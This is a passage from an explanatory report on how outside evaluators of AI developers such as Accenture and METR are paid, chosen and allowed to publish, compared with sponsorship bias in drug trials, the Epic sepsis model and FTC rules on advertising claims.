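Anthropic acknowledged weaknesses in the arrangement in its announcement. It wrote that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them. Stanciuc reported that it also said pooled or government money would be better than its own.

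The lack of a funding system explains why Anthropic is paying, but not why it is paying a firm that sells its product. Shared and public funding already exist on a small scale. METR, the research organisation that ran the trials with open-source programmers, relies on donations from sources that include pooled charitable funds and Britain's AI Security Institute. A developer with $1 billion to spend could give the money to a similar fund and let the fund choose the evaluators.

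### Four tests of independence

Critics say the laboratories are quietly shaping who gets to police them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* asks regulators to take the choice of evaluator away from the companies, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* warns of conflicts of interest when a developer buys other services from its evaluator. Under the standard in Anthropic's October post, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

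These objections concern who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, who controls what it publishes, and whether it does other business with the developer. An evaluator can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. METR is a useful comparison to Accenture because it also worked inside Anthropic in 2026, and published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

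| | Accenture | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Anthropic | Donors, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models |
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who controls publication | Anthropic approves reports by evaluators that are new to it | METR, but Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Who else buys from whom | Accenture uses Claude and installs it for clients | No trade reported |

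### Payment and other business

Accenture looks fairly independent if judged by payment alone. If Anthropic spent its whole $1 billion on Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A small non-profit with one large client would depend on that client much more. However, Accenture's subsidiary Faculty is far smaller, and the contract could easily become a large part of its work.

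The other business between the two companies may be worth more than the evaluation. If Accenture received just 4% of the $2.7 billion Anthropic spent on resellers and installers in the first half of 2026, and the spending continued at that pace, it would get about $216 million a year, slightly more than the evaluation money. Pooled funding would remove only one of Accenture's ties to Anthropic. Accenture would still earn fees from clients who want Claude, and those clients would be less interested in Claude if Faculty published alarming findings about it.

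Accenture has a good reason to look hard for flaws in Claude, since its clients will blame it if Claude fails in a system that its engineers built. But it benefits much less from telling the public about those flaws than from knowing about them privately, so a thorough evaluation followed by a bland report would serve its interests.

Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before its December deal with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Having both partners makes Accenture less dependent on either, which should make it easier to criticize either one. Accenture also has staff inside Anthropic while doing business with Anthropic's main rival.

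A reader can still learn something from an evaluator with these ties. As an invented example, suppose Accenture would give a model a favourable report 98% of the time if the model were safe and 80% of the time if it were not. A favourable report would be only about 1.2 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, so readers should almost ignore it. An unfavourable report would be 10 times as likely for an unsafe model (20% against 2%), so it would be much stronger evidence. The same pattern holds for any evaluator that is very reluctant to criticise, as long as it is free to publish its criticism.

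Individual evaluators can also have ties to developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Evaluators and developers can hire from the same few hundred specialists, so the problem will recur wherever evaluators are good enough for a developer to want to hire them.

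Anthropic disclosed that it was paying Accenture, whereas most people did not initially know that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of original and very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper the same day, but the connection attracted wide attention only in January 2025.

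Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI then explained that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions and had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December and OpenAI had probably used more computing power.

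OpenAI may well have kept its promise about training. But readers in December 2024 assumed that OpenAI had no involvement in FrontierMath, so they gave the 25% score more weight than they would have if they had known that OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to it. Evaluators now have a technical way to address the access problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot at Google DeepMind in which an evaluator could test a model without Google seeing the prompts.

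### Choosing the evaluator, the questions and the software

Anthropic chose METR, as it did Accenture, and METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. So far, criticising Anthropic does not seem to have reduced METR's access to it. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions. By August METR's staff were working inside the company.

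In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's agreement about the low risk is more credible because it has published two unwelcome findings in six months and would probably have published a third. Accenture does not yet have a record of publishing unwelcome findings about Anthropic.

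A developer that can choose its evaluator can also choose what the evaluator examines. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was able to tell the public about this. Illinois will require developers to hire auditors from 2028, but such a requirement still leaves open who picks them.

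The software used to run a test can greatly change a model's score, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The non-profit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) compares two sets of scores that ARC Prize published on the day Astra launched in 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which gives every model the same minimal interface, and 99.9% with OpenAI's software, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

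The 99.9% score cost less to produce than the 62.7% score, at $18,817 against $26,098. Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's software with its reasoning switched off, so the extra 37 points came almost entirely from what the model could remember between requests. Both scores are correct. The 99.9% may matter more to a customer who will run Astra through OpenAI's software, but only the 62.7% allows a fair comparison with models tested in the standard way.

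The widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score came from the standard software. This made Astra look almost 13 times as good, but the like-for-like ratio was about 8. Constantin conceded that The Next Web, which published her article, had itself printed the mismatched pair. ARC Prize had chosen its own software, run both tests and published everything on the first day, yet readers still mostly heard the larger number. Anyone could check the results in a few minutes, though, and OpenAI could not have stopped them.

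### Who decides what the public reads

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators that they could publish their main conclusions without company edits, and OpenAI made a similar promise within days. On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people who knew about the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict control over publication as late as 5 October. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the dispute.

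Both companies feared that people working inside one laboratory would carry its secrets to another. They discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators, and banning evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Accenture's two partnerships make it the sort of firm that would worry them. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

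Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept the right to review and sign off on new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

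The right to approve a report allows much more selective disclosure than the right to cut details from it. Readers know that something is missing if the evaluator may mention a cut, but they may never learn that an unapproved report existed. Stan did not name the new firms, but Accenture is probably one of them, because Anthropic had appointed it less than a month earlier. If so, Faculty's evaluators can see nearly everything but publish only what Anthropic approves, at least for now.

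Anthropic has good reason to be cautious with a newcomer, which may misread a confusing result or accidentally reveal something dangerous. A time limit on the restriction would make it easier to accept. Reuters also saw one contract that, according to Stan, already lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, so at least one laboratory has accepted looser terms.

### What Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment

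METR's terms were better. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that six METR evaluators could publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that Anthropic could still require redactions. Both descriptions were accurate, and METR's assessment of 5 November shows how much they can differ in practice.

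METR had spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the company's use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

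METR stated these conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of research, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's agreement allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, so it published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. In METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, redactions mattered to the conclusions only where METR noted it.

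The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From these numbers alone, Anthropic could have barely sped up or nearly tripled its pace. METR's confidence in a figure near 2 came partly from evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

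METR's access was still very useful to the public because METR could compare Anthropic's private statements with its published ones, which outsiders could not do. In August, Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

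Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is plausible, since a rival would learn a lot from a list of what had and hadn't sped up Anthropic's research, and Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and the two motives are compatible. The finding that Claude had helped to double the pace of research also suited Anthropic's commercial interests, and it came out in the month that the company's shares began trading.

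Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business and science committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

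A company can share documents with a legislature in confidence and still keep them from competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for giving METR access and accepted the redactions as a tradeoff for getting the report, but urged the United States Congress to subpoena the full version. A committee with its own technical advisers could then check whether the redacted evidence supports a figure near 2 without revealing it to Anthropic's rivals.

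## What medicine learned about results reported by sponsors

American drug companies have long had to show officials results that they do not publish, which is close to what the British committee asked of Anthropic. They also pay for most of the research on their own products. According to *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), industry funds about 70% of clinical trials, and a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. These trials are so numerous that researchers have been able to measure both the bias in their results and the effect of remedies.

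### The size of the bias

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published the standard estimate in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues combined 75 papers that had compared sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to produce results that favoured the sponsor's product (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often than those of other studies did.

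Checking a sponsored study's methods is a poor way to detect the bias, because sponsored trials were not generally worse in design. The Cochrane reviewers found no difference in how sponsored and other trials randomised patients or kept track of them, and sponsored trials were better at hiding from patients and doctors who was getting which drug. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), found 13 analyses of research methods, none of which rated industry's work as poorer.

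The ratios do not prove that sponsorship causes good results, because companies may pay to test drugs that work. To address this, Oostrom compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. Three trials are too few to draw a conclusion about that pair, but across all the pairs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer had sponsored the trial.

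A well-run trial can mislead because of what the drug is compared with. A new drug may beat a placebo and still be worse than the drug doctors already prescribe. A company that tests against a rival drug can make the rival look weak by giving it at a low dose, or bring out its side effects by giving it at a high dose. OpenAI made a similar choice of comparison when it measured GPT-5's cloning method against an unmodified kit.

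The choice of outcome matters just as much. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would save lives. A trial published in 1991 counted deaths and cardiac arrests instead, and patients did worse on the drugs. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) lists it as the only one of 30 older heart trials that showed harm.

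Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reported that the Cochrane reviewers thought a sponsor could also influence a study at other points, including its conduct, its analysis and the "spin" in its conclusions. Oostrom tried to separate these causes and found that companies tended to choose weak comparison drugs. But among trials of the same drugs, sponsored and unsponsored trials had similar doses, lengths and patients, and differences in which trials were published accounted for most of the 49%.

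### What the regulator saw and what journals printed

A company seeking approval to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. This lets researchers compare the complete record with the published one. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison for four newer antidepressants and compared the results with the group's 2008 study of 12 older ones. The numbers of unpublished trials of the older drugs come from two other papers on the same data, *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* and *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (2008).

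| | 12 older drugs | 4 drugs approved 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Successful, in the FDA's judgement | 37 | 15 |
| – published as successful | 36 | 15 |
| Not successful | 37 | 15 |
| – published as not successful | 4 | 7 |
| – published as if successful | 11 | 2 |
| – never published | 22 | 6 |
| Average effect, FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect, journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

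Journal articles made the older drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did, and the newer ones about a fifth more effective, as measured by the average advantage over placebo in standard deviations. A doctor who read every published trial of the older drugs would have thought that more than nine in ten trials had succeeded, when only half had.

The table also gives real likelihood ratios. Among the older trials, successful ones were about 3.3 times as likely as unsuccessful ones to lead to an article reporting success (36 of 37 against 11 of 37). For the newer drugs the ratio was 7.5. Non-publication was even more informative, because unsuccessful older trials were 22 times as likely as successful ones to go unpublished. But readers can learn from non-publication only if they know that the trial took place.

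Vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, is an example of selective publication in which every published number was accurate. The FDA had seven trials of it, and journals published only the two that succeeded. Desvenlafaxine, another newer drug, had five unsuccessful trials, two of which were published only as a combined analysis in a single article. The article accounted for patients who had dropped out with a different method from the planned one, which made the combined result statistically significant. It left the separate, non-significant results out of the abstract and did not report them until the fifth page of the results section.

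Reporting clearly improved between the two groups of drugs, and every trial of the two newest drugs was reported openly. Turner and colleagues think new transparency rules probably played a major part, but they say lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the change even without them. Four drugs are also a small sample.

### Registration and what it did not fix

ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public registry, opened in 2000. In 2004 a committee of leading journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance, and the following year registrations rose by 73% in five months.

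Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

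Another result suggests that registration mattered. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose the main measure after their trials ended, they could have announced success in almost half of the trials, not far from the earlier 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that this doesn't prove registration caused the drop. Registration arrived at the same time for the whole sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 fits the data equally well. Ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Eighteen of the 25 later trials on their list had received funding before the registry opened, so they must have registered partway through. Registration could have stopped those researchers from switching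 measures at the end, but it can't have affected how they designed the trials.

Oostrom provides separate evidence from trials of psychiatric drugs. Sponsorship by a drug's manufacturer gave the drug a smaller advantage in registered trials than in unregistered ones, and the advantage was also smaller after journals began to require registration. Other practices changed in those years too, but both comparisons link registration to a smaller sponsorship advantage.

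Registration works only if somebody compares the finished paper with the plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published between October 2015 and January 2016. The plans were public, and all five journals had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report the outcomes they planned. Even so, according to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the 67 trials left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so, an average of more than five of each per trial. Many of these were secondary outcomes, so the trials' main results were not necessarily wrong. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the trials.

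*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains that American law requires companies and universities to register certain trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to post summary results within a year of completion. The duty dates from 2007, but *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* notes that the FDA could not fine anyone until a further rule in 2016. Turner and colleagues wrote in their 2022 study that more than $5 billion in potential fines had built up and that the government had not collected them.

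Sponsors did comply when they needed the regulator's approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers trials that companies submitted to win approval for neuropsychiatric drugs. All 41 trials covered by the law had posted results, compared with 10% of the trials from before it. Before the law, 17 of 29 unsuccessful trials went unpublished or were published with a misleading interpretation, compared with 1 of 6 afterwards. A company waiting for permission to sell a drug has a much stronger reason to post its results than a university that has finished its trial and has no prospect of a fine.

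*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that the registry held more than 500,000 studies as of July 2024, and that most of them, including observational studies and the earliest drug trials, do not have to post results.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals also buy prediction software, and the evidence for it has looked more like the evidence for other AI products. Epic Systems sells the electronic patient records that more than half of American hospitals and health systems use. It added a model that regularly updates each patient's risk score for sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, so that staff can begin treatment early.

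Sepsis prediction models are usually judged by the chance that they score a random patient who gets sepsis above a random patient who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's information sheet for hospitals gave 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan, an Epic customer, published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which found 0.63 across 38,455 stays in the university's own hospitals.

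The model raised alerts in 6,971 of those stays, or 18%. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, and only about one alert in eight was correct. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts. These were the patients an early warning could have helped most.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that doctors are already worried. In 2024 the university's researchers limited the first version of Epic's model to data from before any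 treatment or test for sepsis, and it did no better than a coin toss. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests that some of the model's data reflected doctors' own suspicions.

In an earlier joint study, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), Bennett, Russell and colleagues tested the model at five Colorado hospitals. One of the nine authors worked for Epic. They too used billing codes, and the model scored 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. But it typically reached its alert level seven hours after staff had first drawn blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The team published this result, the most damaging in the study, despite the vendor's involvement, but still concluded that the model predicted sepsis "moderately accurately".

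Some customers also had a material connection to Epic. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarised a 2021 investigation by the health news site STAT, which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million under a programme that rewards them for adopting its technology. Epic replied that the programme required a sepsis model but not necessarily Epic's, and that it did not charge for its own model. It also cited a 22% fall in sepsis deaths at one customer, Prisma Health, and a 7% fall at another, Yale. Readers would need to know whether either customer had received a payment to judge these figures. The programme continues, and one Louisiana health system received $755,000, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic’s 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars*.

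Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reported that the new version adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic also began to recommend that each hospital train the model on its own patients' data before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic said it had started work on the new version four months before the Michigan study came out, so the study can't have been the only reason for the changes.

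Epic reported accuracy of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version of its sepsis model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), including several of the Michigan researchers, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found accuracy of 0.82 to 0.92. Accuracy was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. The old version, running silently on the same patients, did worse at every site.

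This time the vendor's figures held up, though the researchers had learned them from Epic staff in a video meeting, not from a publication. But at a setting that catches 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients the model flags do not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the model saves lives.

### Which remedies needed enforcement

Michigan could test Epic's model without a regulator because it had Epic's scores and its own patients' records, and was free to publish. The new version suggests that a vendor will adopt a stricter definition once customers know to ask for one. But publishing the test was not enough to end use of the first version. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using it.

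Of medicine's remedies for sponsorship bias, naming the sponsor did the least on its own. Most trial reports state who paid, which let researchers measure the bias but did not remove it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials (92%) funded by industry alone. Successful trials get more citations, so the figure for all trials is surely lower. Oostrom estimates that properly discounting sponsored results would reduce approvals of psychiatric drugs by about 10%, unless doctors and regulators already do so.

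Trial registration depended on journal editors refusing unregistered trials and on outsiders checking published papers against the registered plans. The duty to post results needed a regulator that could withhold something sponsors wanted. The FDA's files were the strongest remedy, because companies could not choose which trials went into them. Turner and colleagues also favour Registered Reports, in which a journal accepts or rejects a study based on its question and methods before anyone has seen the results. More than 300 journals offer this format, but few leading medical journals do.

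Several of these remedies would be harder to apply to AI because its products change quickly. A drug remains the same molecule for decades, so a slow trial of it is still useful. The main independent test of Epic's second version appeared more than three years after its release, and OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o by the time the Penda trial's results came out. This pace is a good reason to avoid very long trials of a single model, but companies could still register their studies, since they can file a plan for a six-week pilot as easily as for a six-year trial.

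No American or British authority has to approve a general-purpose AI model before its developer can sell it, except for particular medical uses. In May 2026, for example, the FDA cleared a Bayesian Health device that flags sepsis, as STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reported. But nobody holds a complete file of the pilots for an ordinary business tool, so nobody could repeat Turner's comparison. Cochrane's 1.27 comes from a field with regulators, registries and placebos, so it is a doubtful guide to AI announcements, where the bias could easily be larger without them.

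AI developers and their partners also tend to announce commercial outcomes, such as minutes saved, chats handled or pull requests merged. Each is counted in its own way, so the results are harder to combine than those of antidepressant trials, which measure changes in similar depression scores. The nearest medical equivalent is research on whether a drug is worth its price. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviews such studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs, and every study in it sponsored by a drug company concluded that the company's own statin was good value, including against competing statins.

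## What the law already requires of such claims

AI developers don't need a regulator's approval to announce a result, but in the United States their announcements must comply with laws on advertising and the sale of shares, most of which are much older than AI products. A few newer laws on the dangers of advanced AI also apply to developers.

### Evidence before the advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive advertising. In its policy statement, the FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they publish it. A company that advertises a 40% saving and tests it only afterwards has broken this rule, even if the test confirms the figure.

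A developer is still responsible for a claim when it quotes a partner making it. The Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides define an endorsement as any promotional message that the audience is likely to take for the views or experience of someone other than the advertiser, and an organisation can be an endorser. An endorsement may not convey anything that would be deceptive if the advertiser claimed it directly, even if the two companies are unconnected. The agency explained in *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the notice that introduced the current guides, that an advertiser who republishes a stranger's favourable review becomes liable for it.

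OpenAI's customer story about Klarna probably counts as an endorsement under this definition. If so, OpenAI needed a reasonable basis for the claim about 700 agents before posting it, and Klarna's press release may not have been enough. OpenAI may well have seen Klarna's calculations, but outsiders can't tell, because the law requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims but not to publish it.

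The clearest AI case with numbers concerns Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as more than 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's customers submitted marketing material. On non-academic text written by AI, the model was right about 53% of the time.

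Workado's 98% figure may have been close to the truth for academic essays, in which case the company's mistake was to apply it to everything else. OpenAI's headline about cheaper protein synthesis has a milder version of this problem because the 40% figure came from a single protein, though OpenAI listed that as a limitation.

Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order 3–0, in August 2025 according to MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado* (2025). Workado must have reliable evidence at the time it makes any claim about its detection products, keep that evidence, and tell customers about the settlement. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim, which is more than the law requires of companies not under such an order. The published terms did not include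 a fine.

Even a company that wants to comply faces a vague standard. The law firm Crowell concluded in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims was still developing and would probably require information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

The FTC's authority covers only commercial speech, so a scientific paper is usually outside it, but promotion based on the paper can fall within it. In the guides' example, a film critic's review becomes an endorsement when the film's producer puts an excerpt in an advertisement, and the excerpt is deceptive if it does not fairly reflect the review. OpenAI's announcement of the first Penda study would probably pass this test, because it reported, though late, that the difference in patients' recovery was not significant.

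Withholding evidence can also be deceptive. In another of the guides' examples, a drug company shows a dermatologist a sound study of an acne treatment but withholds a larger, better-controlled one that found no significant improvement. If the dermatologist then calls the treatment "clinically proven", the company is liable but the dermatologist is not.

GitHub's silence about the first, abandoned Accenture trial is a weaker legal case, because that trial's result was very uncertain. The claim that Copilot "doesn't sacrifice quality for speed" is more open to legal challenge, because GitHub left out the fall in the share of builds that succeeded.

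### Ties that readers would not expect

The guides require clear disclosure of a material connection when a significant minority of the audience would not know about it or expect it. The advertiser need not give every detail of the connection, but must disclose enough for readers to judge its importance. Online, the disclosure should be unavoidable.

OpenAI was the lead investor in Red Queen Bio, which fits this description well, but the announcement of their result didn't mention the investment. OpenAI could reply that the announcement was research, not advertising, though the announcement also promoted a model that OpenAI sells. The Retro announcement did mention Altman's investment, in its final lines. Under the guides, if a paid athlete praises a clinic during a television interview, a disclosure in the programme's closing credits is inadequate, and OpenAI's note has a similar weakness.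 Siemiatkowski's stake in OpenAI is the hardest of the three to judge, because it was small and indirect, and the guides exempt connections too insignificant to affect an endorsement's credibility. No regulator appears to have challenged any of these announcements.

A company that advertises research it paid for should disclose the payment, even if an outside organisation designed and ran the study. But it need not disclose a reasonable fee for a certification, because readers expect certifiers to charge. If Anthropic advertised a favourable evaluation by Accenture, readers might expect Accenture to have charged a fee, but many would not expect it to earn money from installing Anthropic's product.

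The FTC has enforced these rules against accessiBe, which claimed that its AI tool could make any website meet the international accessibility guidelines for people with disabilities. According to the FTC, the company also presented articles and reviews as independent opinions without disclosing its connections to the reviewers. Hunton's *AI Company Required to Pay $1 Million for Falsely Touting Capabilities* adds that accessiBe allegedly asked some reviewers to remove labels showing that it had paid for their work. The company agreed to pay $1 million, and the order became final in April 2025.

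### When the reader is a business

Most readers who might act on a joint announcement are businesses, and the FTC treats them as consumers. *The FTC Thinks B2B ‘Customers’ Are ‘Consumers’* (Bieker and Leach, 2022) explains that Section 5 does not define "consumer" and that the agency has long applied the word to small and medium-sized firms. As of 2022, only a few district courts had considered whether businesses count as consumers.

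A federal appeals court has since upheld a judgment of this kind. Corpay sold fuel cards to businesses and advertised savings on each gallon. One card promised 5 cents a gallon, but its customers received an average of 0.1 cents. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Corpay, Inc*, Judge Rosenbaum (2026) called the evidence against the company overwhelming, and the court also upheld liability against its chief executive on four of the five counts. Corpay's customers included FedEx and Coca-Cola, but about three-quarters had ten cards or fewer, so a developer selling to a multinational bank could still argue that the bank's technical staff were not misled.

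The buyer's expertise affects what the seller must disclose, because the FTC considers how a reasonable member of the target audience would understand an advertisement. A technology manager at a large company may assume that reference customers get discounts, but a small clinic might not, nor might the journalists and officials who read the same announcement.

Business endorsers have duties too. In one of the guides' examples, the president of a cleaning service says on television that the service uses a particular cleanser instead of leading rivals because of how it performs. This counts as an expert endorsement, so the service must have experience with a reasonable number of the rival products. It does not need to have run side-by-side tests, because the president does not claim that it chose the cleanser by comparing it with others. By that standard, a security company that says an AI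 model is better than others needs experience with the others.

The guides are stricter about quoting only the most satisfied customers, at least in consumer advertising. If a heat-pump seller accurately quotes three households that saved $100, $125 and $150 a month, but fewer than 20% of buyers save $100 or more, readers will still take those savings as typical. The seller must therefore state what buyers can generally expect. "Results not typical" is not enough, since the FTC found in tests that such disclaimers did little to change what readers believed. Average results can also mislead. If a diet programme reports the typical weight loss of people who stayed for six months, and only a fifth did, readers still don't know what a person who joins can expect. GitHub's adoption rate at Accenture had a similar weakness, since it counted from the day a programmer received a licence.

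These principles would be useful for business software, but the guides place them in a section on consumer endorsements, and it is unclear how strictly the FTC would apply them to a corporate customer's story. The agency's newer rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, allows fines for knowing violations. FTC staff say it does not cover endorsements by businesses, except when a company passes off an organisation it controls as an independent reviewer. The rule would therefore not apply to most joint claims about AI.

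The Lanham Act also lets a company sue a rival whose false or misleading promotion has harmed it (Miller, 2011, *Not Just for Consumers*). The Act does not give customers this right. A rival AI developer has the expertise to find flaws in a joint claim, but it may publish similar claims itself and not want a judge to examine them.

### The FTC's position in late 2026

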